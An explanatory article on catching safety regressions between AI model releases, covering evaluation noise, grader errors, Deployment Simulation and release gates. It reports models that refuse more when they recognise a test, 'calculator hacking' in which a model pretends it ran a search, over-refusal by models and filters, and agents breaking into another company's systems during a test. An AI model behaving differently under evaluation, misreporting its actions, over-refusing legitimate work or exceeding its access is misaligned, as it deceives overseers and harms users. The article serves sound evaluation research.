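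A developer who requires the new version to pass a non-inferiority test in every category does not need this correction. A model that is too unsafe in one category would have to pass that category's test, which happens at most about 5% of the time at the significance level used in the simulation. However, this requirement also makes safe models fail more often. If a safe model has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. Raising that 1% to 80% takes about 2.3 times as many prompts in each category.

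Testing many candidates makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass. In another simulation, Zhang, Wu and Qian gave 100 slightly unsafe candidates the same non-inferiority test and released any that passed. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The candidates' results were independent, so the effect would probably be smaller for checkpoints from one training run. A developer can avoid the problem by using development prompts to choose one candidate, then testing only that one on fresh prompts. If it fails, the developer keeps the old version in service.

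This protection can block real improvements. The researchers tried the procedure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with only 35 to 37 test examples per digit. It rejected every proposed update, even in an experiment where further training had raised average accuracy.

### Chance in training and in answering

A model's safety score can depend on chance in training, and testing with more prompts does not remove this effect. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data, repeating each run with five random seeds, and measured the share of 440 harmful requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B after four passes through the Dolly dataset fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

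The seed may not account for the whole gap, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of each token partly random. This randomness alone could give each score a standard deviation of up to about two points. Fine-tuning made the models less safe with every seed, so the noise did not hide this large effect. But the noise could easily hide or mimic a difference of a few points between two data recipes.

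Other studies found smaller variation. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on several tasks in turn, and the attack success rate had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 points across three seeds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds and found differences of up to 2.3 points in unsafe answers but 8.0 points in over-refusal on one test. These experiments repeated only the fine-tuning, and Chang and colleagues found that repeating pretraining adds further variation.

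If the released version gives more harmful answers than its predecessor, users face a greater risk even if an unlucky random seed caused the change. But to attribute the regression to the data recipe, a developer has to train several models on each recipe, as in comparisons of pretraining data.

A model does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt five times at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. On average, the five answers did not all get the same label for 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

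At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely token, so its answers should not vary, but rounding differences in the hardware can still change them. Some flips came from the grader, which occasionally gave different labels to identical answers, and many flips were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen pooled all the temperatures and used only two labels, the flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on whether partial help counted as compliance.

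Flips in opposite directions largely cancel out, so a flip rate of 19.4% usually changes a safety score by much less than 19.4 points. If 200 of 1,000 prompts are toss-ups and the model always answers the rest the same way, the total score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that repeat runs without random sampling changed 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts. Most of these changes cancelled out, but one summary measure still moved by 0.01 to 0.06.

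Small tests are much noisier. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) ran a 100-prompt attack test with five seeds, and one model's safety rate had a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

Testing each prompt only once can also understate the risk from persistent users. For prompts that produced full compliance at least once in Larsen's experiment, a typical user would need only about two attempts to get it. A developer that samples several answers should therefore state whether its score counts answers or prompts. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, reported failures on 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five answers to each. Readers cannot tell from this what share of the answers was harmful.

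### Errors by graders

A grader can also fail without an obvious sign. In their work on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used Claude to score answers on a conversation benchmark with six safety questions. Claude refused to score two of the six, whatever the tested model had answered. The software treated each refusal as a normal response and averaged the remaining four scores, so the report looked complete.

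The researchers noticed the problem through a field that records why the grader stopped writing. They searched their old logs and found the same gap in all eight earlier reports on the benchmark. They now print the number of scored answers and the number of grader refusals beside each average.

In this case, the grader skipped the same questions for every model. A grader that skipped only especially harmful answers would distort the results more, because it would remove the worst failures. If 10 of 100 answers are harmful and the grader skips five of them, the measured rate falls from 10% to 5.3% (5 of 95).

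Checking that every answer has a score reveals missing grades, but people must read the answers to find incorrect grades. In a separate test of 218 harmful prompts, Menezes and colleagues read the six answers that a simple rule had marked as non-refusals. Four were refusals in unexpected wording, and only one was a real safety failure, which lowered the failure rate from 2.8% to 0.5%. However, they did not check the 212 answers that the rule had counted as refusals, so they would have missed any harmful answers among them.

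A better check is to have people label a random sample of the answers graded "safe" and "harmful" without knowing which version wrote them. Suppose a grader marks 50 of the old version's 1,000 answers and 70 of the new version's 1,000 answers as harmful. If reviewers find that 80% of the old version's marked answers are harmful but only 55% of the new version's are, the true counts are about 40 and 39. The apparent regression disappears, provided the grader missed few harmful answers from either version.

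Graders make different errors on different models. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight graders the same answers from Llama 2 7B and its successor, Llama 3 8B, to 520 disguised harmful requests. Two of the graders disagreed about which model was easier to attack.

| Labels from | Attack success rate, Llama 2 | Attack success rate, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
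| A human reviewer | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

HarmBench's classifier failed to flag many of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The moderation tool flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, often because they mentioned bombs or weapons. A tester could report an improvement, a regression or almost no change, depending on the grader. The human labels are also an imperfect standard, because they came from only one person.

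The wording of a grader's instructions also affects the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) had one model grade the same answers with 12 differently worded prompts. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Copyright requests were by far the most sensitive category. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which wording was best, but a developer comparing two versions of a model has to grade both with the same instructions.

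Even if the grader stays fixed, a new model version may write in a style that the grader handles badly. In the Canadian fine-tuning study, for example, Llama Guard marked one-word answers as harmful. Jailbreaks can also produce unusual text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic graders with human labels on jailbroken answers and found that the graders often did little better than chance. Its sample contained only answers that another grader had already marked as harmful, which probably made the task harder than usual.

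### Tests that have become too easy

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models score near the highest level anyone has reached and their scores are too close to distinguish statistically. A study cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) used a similar measure and found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Those benchmarks covered many subjects besides safety, but OpenAI also gave saturation as the reason for replacing its Standard safety tests.

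A safety test with a score near 100% can detect a collapse in refusals because the score has plenty of room to fall, but it is much worse at detecting a loss that affects only difficult prompts. Suppose a test has 480 easy prompts that both versions of a model always refuse and 20 hard ones. If the old version fails to refuse 5 of the hard prompts and the new one fails to refuse 10, failures on hard prompts have doubled, but the overall score falls only from 99% to 98%. Detecting that one-point fall would take about 2,300 prompts per version. On a test of only similar hard prompts, the score would fall from 75% to 50%, and about 55 prompts per version would be enough to detect the change.

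Hard prompts make comparisons more sensitive, but real conversations give a better estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models write in their chain of thought that a prompt is probably part of a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews studies in which such models refused more often, inflating their safety scores. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

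*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) took chains of thought in which a model had mentioned being tested, cut them off before that point and let the model continue. Some of the continuations mentioned a test. When the original remark had been about a safety test, the model refused 76.3% of the time if the continuation mentioned a test and 67.2% if it did not. When the remark had been about a capability test, the model refused 54.0% of the time if the continuation mentioned a test and 32.9% if it did not.

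These differences do not show that recognising a test caused the refusals, because a suspicious-looking prompt could cause both the recognition and the refusal. In the study's closest approach to a controlled comparison, leaving the original remark in place raised the refusal rate by only 3.9 points when the remark concerned safety. When it concerned capability, the increase was 0.8 points and not statistically significant. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* also cites experiments that give stronger evidence of a causal effect. In those experiments, researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested and changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

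Even a modest effect of test recognition on refusal rates can hide a regression if the new version recognises tests more often than the old one. Suppose the old version refuses 90% of harmful prompts when it recognises a test and 80% when it does not, and the new version's refusal rate is three percentage points lower in both cases.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test prompts recognised | 20% | 60% |
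| Refusal when it recognises a test | 90% | 87% |
| Refusal when it does not | 80% | 77% |
| Overall test score | 82% | 83% |

The new version scores one point higher on the test even though it refuses less often in ordinary use. More prompts of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

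## Which checks before release would catch a regression

A model is less likely to recognise a test if the prompts come from real conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI published a check based on this idea, called Deployment Simulation. It estimates how a candidate model would have answered the previous model's users, and uses this to estimate how often the candidate will misbehave in ordinary use.

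### How Deployment Simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
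4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the rates with the forecast.

The team tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. It tracked 20 behaviours, including harassment, help with violent crime and lying about the results of a search. In the simulations, the rate of hateful content violations rose from 14.3 per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for its successor, GPT-5.4. After release, the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. The simulations correctly predicted an increase but underestimated the new rate.

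The researchers compared Deployment Simulation's forecasts with the results of OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests. They made 27 comparisons, covering nine kinds of disallowed content in each of three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the difficult-prompt tests did so in 7. Separating the increases from the decreases in the published results shows how well each method warned of a regression.

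| Real change after release | Cases | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers rose at least 1.5-fold | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Harmful answers fell at least 1.5-fold | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Smaller change | 14 | 8 | 9 |

For regressions alone, the advantage is only two cases, both involving extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the difficult extremism prompts, so that test could not show a change. Both methods missed the remaining rise, which was in disallowed sexual content. They predicted a fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 answers.

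The sample is also small. The methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and simulation was right in all five, which would happen about 3% of the time if the two were equally good. Nine of the 13 forecasts were retrospective. The other four were for GPT-5.4. The team revised its method after that model's release but finalized the four forecasts before looking at the real rates.

Simulated conversations seem to solve much of the problem of models recognising tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in each group of conventional tests. But those conventional tests mostly covered coding, mathematics, cheating and deception, so the gap may be smaller for tests of refusal.

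### Where the forecasts fail

Overall, Deployment Simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Among behaviours whose rate had changed at least 1.5-fold, it was closer for 8 of 11. The simulation can still be useful, because a forecast of no change can never warn of a regression, but its errors could produce false alarms when behaviour is stable.

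The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so a developer relying on the forecast would have expected a large fall when the rate in fact roughly tripled.

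Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. They had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again, and the results should have matched its real rates but often did not. A perfect copy of the service would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold. In its July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI therefore compared simulations of the new and old models, so that shared errors would cancel out. In a similar check on GPT-5.5, the typical simulated rate was within a factor of 1.2 of the real one. But OpenAI had changed its method too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so the fifth step was missing for that model.

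The rates also depend on what users ask. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed at the switch to the next model. A rise after release may therefore come from a change in what users ask.

A more basic limit is that the method can miss rare misuse. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the lowest rate the method could measure in these experiments was about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The method is also poorly suited to jailbreaks, because an attacker adapts to each answer, while the simulation regenerates a single answer to a message written for another model. The sample excluded business accounts, developers' direct access to the models, and Temporary Chats. OpenAI presents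 the method as a supplement to attack testing.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of this check without OpenAI's private data. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What the other checks can catch

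The earliest check is to reject any data recipe or checkpoint that falls below a minimum safety score. It's the only check that directly prevents a developer from choosing an unsafe model for its capability, and it works best while safer candidates are still available. By the end of development there may be only one finished model, which the developer can release, repair or pass over for the old one. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required models to pass a set of alignment tests before most staff could use them as coding agents. Those tests did not measure refusal, but a developer could use a refusal test in the same way. However, using a test repeatedly for selection inflates its scores.

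Testing a new model and its predecessor on the same prompts shows whether the new one behaves worse. The developer has to use the same graders and settings for both, and the settings have to match ordinary use. For the August update to ChatGPT, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest level of reasoning effort, which most users get, and its capability tests at the highest. A comparison with the predecessor covers only behaviours that someone has written a test for, so it would probably have missed calculator hacking when it first appeared.

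Developers should test a new model against both old and new jailbreaks. Replaying old ones shows whether earlier repairs still work. New ones are necessary because a model can resist its predecessor's jailbreaks and still be easier to attack, as Mitra found with Gemma 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company ran both tests on GPT-6 Astra, using its latest automated attackers for the new attacks. To compare two versions fairly, a developer should use the same attacker with the same resources against each. This can take a lot of computing time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search for jailbreaks that work across many requests.

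A test result applies only to the checkpoint the developer tested. Refusal can fall during later training, as it did in Lu and colleagues' branches, so the developer has to repeat the tests after each further training stage and after any late repair.

The last check is a staged rollout, in which a small group gets the new version first and the developer can withdraw it. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only if the developer looks for them. The first users of the sycophantic GPT-4o update liked it, and OpenAI took their approval as a reason to release it. Reliably detecting a small change, such as a rise in harmful answers from 0.05% to 0.07%, also takes about 235,000 graded answers from each version, which is feasible for ChatGPT but not for a small service. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so it has to finish its checks before release.

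### A worked example of a release gate

A release gate turns these checks into a decision by fixing the pass marks in advance. In this invented example, a developer has five candidates to replace its current model. It first tests them on development prompts and rejects any candidate that

- answers plainly worded harmful prompts safely at a rate more than 1 point below the current model's
- answers disguised harmful prompts safely at a rate more than 2 points below the current model's
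- refuses more than 10% of harmless prompts.

| Model | Capability score | Plain harmful prompts answered safely | Disguised harmful prompts answered safely | Harmless prompts refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 70.0 | 99.0% | 90.0% | 8.0% | |
| A | 74.1 | 98.5% | 83.0% | 5.0% | Rejected: disguised prompts |
| B | 73.6 | 98.8% | 90.0% | 8.5% | Passes |
| C | 73.2 | 99.6% | 96.0% | 17.0% | Rejected: over-refusal |
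| D | 72.4 | 99.1% | 91.5% | 7.5% | Passes |
| E | 71.2 | 97.2% | 91.0% | 6.0% | Rejected: plain prompts |

Choosing by capability score alone would favour A, which is much easier to jailbreak than the current model. Only B and D pass the gate, and the developer picks B because it is more capable. The developer then tests B and the current model on prompts that weren't used to make that choice. B passes this test only if the 95% interval for each change from the current model stays within the limit.

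| Fresh prompts | Current model | B | 95% interval for the change, in points | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 plain harmful, answered safely | 99.0% | 98.9% | −0.7 to +0.5 | Fall of 1 point |
| 3,000 disguised harmful, answered safely | 90.0% | 89.5% | −1.3 to +0.3 | Fall of 2 points |
| 1,000 harmless, refused | 8.0% | 8.3% | −1.0 to +1.6 | Rise of 2 points |

With the gate, the developer releases B instead of A. B scores half a point lower on capability, but releasing it avoids a fall of about seven points in resistance to disguised requests.

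The outcome depends on choices the developer made beforehand. B would have failed with a 1-point margin for disguised prompts. It would also have failed with the same failure rates on only 600 disguised prompts, because the interval would have run from −2.4 to +1.4. After a failure, the developer should keep the current model in service and not simply try D on the same prompts. D also gets no credit under this gate for being safer than B. To reward extra safety, a developer would have to include it in the ranking as well as in the pass marks.

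### The recorded cases against the checks

Developers have also recorded a regression called calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of that release and it flagged the behaviour, so the audit would have caught it before release.

The second is OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5. Futurism reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave both models 120 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 and GPT-4o to 52. If the two sets of answers were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect improvements it had made in October 2025.

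In the table, "caught" means the check revealed the problem before general release. "Could have" and "unlikely" are judgements based on the kind of behaviour involved.

| Case | Comparison on the same prompts | Old and new attacks | Deployment Simulation | Staged rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, flattery | Could have, with a test for it | Unlikely | Could have | Missed: users liked it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, policy violations | Caught, after the preview opened | Unknown | Could have | Unknown |
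| Early Claude Opus 4, harmful system prompts | Could have | Probably caught | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| GPT-5, self-harm and eating disorders | Could have, if the loss was real | Unlikely | Could have | Unknown |
| GPT-5.1, calculator hacking | Unlikely: no test existed | Unlikely | Could have | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, gore, sexual content and self-harm | Caught | Found no clear change | Unknown for the August version | Found no rise for self-harm |
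| GPT-6.1 Astra, honesty and authority | Caught | Unlikely | Unknown | Not reached |
| GPT-6 Luna, sexual content in under-18 tests | Probably caught | Unlikely | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2, jailbreaks | Unknown | Caught | Unlikely | Unknown |

The table leaves out two checks, safety conditions during selection and repeated tests after each training stage, because developers have published too little about either to judge them case by case.

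Comparing a model with its predecessor has the best record of catching regressions, partly because developers publish that check most often. But finding a regression did not always stop a release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-5.6 Sol, and outsiders can't check either decision against a threshold. When its July forecast for Sol showed more disallowed sexual content, OpenAI wrote that the model met its "safety bar" but did not say what rate would have failed. A fixed threshold for blocking release would probably have changed more of these outcomes than another test.

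### Objections to release gates

Developers may start training models to pass the release checks. This does no harm if the training makes models safer in general, but a model can also learn to handle the test prompts and little else. Developers can reduce this risk by testing on material that played no part in training. Some of OpenAI's alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra date from after the model had finished training, and some of its jailbreak tests used attackers held out from training. Comparing forecasts with real conversations after release also helps, because a developer cannot easily train for conversations that have not happened yet, but none of these measures protects a check that uses the same prompts for years.

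A safety gate with no limit on over-refusal would favor models that refuse too much, since candidate C would win on safety in the worked example. The limit has to cover filters as well as the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the model's extra safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. When a request triggered GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, OpenAI let the user retry it on a less capable model.

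A gate can also enforce a rule that some users think is too strict. Mowshowitz thought slightly more sexual content and gore from GPT-5.6 Sol was "probably better", and cared more about rates in real use than about results on difficult prompts. This is a reason for developers to set different margins for different harms. They might tolerate a small rise in gore but no measurable decline in safety on requests for weapons.

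Checks before release can delay a model, though running the tests takes far less computing than training does. Comparing two versions on 5,000 prompts, for example, requires 10,000 answers. Writing new attacks and having people check the grader take longer. The most serious delay comes when a model fails, because users then go without its improvements, some of which may concern safety. GPT-5.6 Sol gave better health answers and made fewer factual errors than the model it replaced, so blocking it over its handling of gore would have kept those improvements from users. A developer can sometimes keep the improvements without accepting the regression, by repairing the model or releasing it only for uses in which it passed.

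OpenAI has accepted longer delays when it thought the danger was greater. It paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and held back parts of GPT-6 Astra's release while it strengthened the safeguards.

Testing the model itself is useful even when an online service filters its answers. If a filter stops a fixed share of harmful answers, the rate that users see rises in proportion to the model's rate. For example, if the filter stops 90% and the model's rate rises from 2% to 4%, users see harmful answers to 0.4% of prompts instead of 0.2%. If the filter misses all the additional harmful answers, perhaps because they use unfamiliar wording, the rate rises to 2.2%. The strongest argument against testing the model itself is that a small regression may matter little when a well-tested filter covers the relevant harm.

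Filters also vary between models and subjects. In July, OpenAI gave two of the three GPT-5.6 models classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and focus on sensitive subjects. A sensible release check would test the model alone and then the whole service, with a separate pass mark for each.

### What company frameworks and laws require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards mainly in response to new capabilities. GPT-6 Astra needed stronger safeguards because it reached the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Refusal is one of these safeguards, and Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the framework requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize"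 the risk of severe harm, and a model could meet that standard while refusing less often than its predecessor.

When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August, for example, it assessed the new versions of Sol and Luna under the framework and gave them the same risk levels as the July versions. The losses on gore, sexual content and self-harm appeared in a separate part of the card and did not affect the risk levels. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published frameworks by November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025).

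California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the topics it must cover, including safeguards, outside assessments and the decision to deploy. The list focuses on catastrophic risk and does not include a comparison with the model's previous version.

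The law defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A model that had become more willing to help with biological weapons could meet this threshold, but one that wrote more gore or gave worse answers about self-harm almost certainly would not. It is also unclear whether a routine monthly update counts as a substantial modification.

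Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for evaluation throughout a model's life. According to the European Commission, this chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign the chapter must base release decisions on whether "systemic" risks are acceptable, so a loss of refusal matters to the decision if it makes such a risk unacceptable.

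Some of the code's requirements would help an investigator look for regressions. The Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) notes that a company must list the topics on which it intends the model to refuse instructions. An investigator could test successive versions against that list. The institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that outside evaluators should get access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, which would let them look for regressions that filters hide.

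The code also lets companies compare a model with an earlier one, but mainly to qualify for lighter requirements. A company does not need outside evaluators if it has shown that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. It also does not have to publish a summary of its safety report for such a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a section on similarly safe models in its template for companies following the code.

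According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, whether two models count as similarly safe depends partly on whether they perform comparably on benchmarks. If the benchmarks measure dangerous capabilities, they can show that an update is no better at designing a weapon than its predecessor, but not whether it is more willing to help. An update with unchanged capabilities and weaker refusals could then qualify for less outside scrutiny, unless the company also compared how often the two versions refuse.
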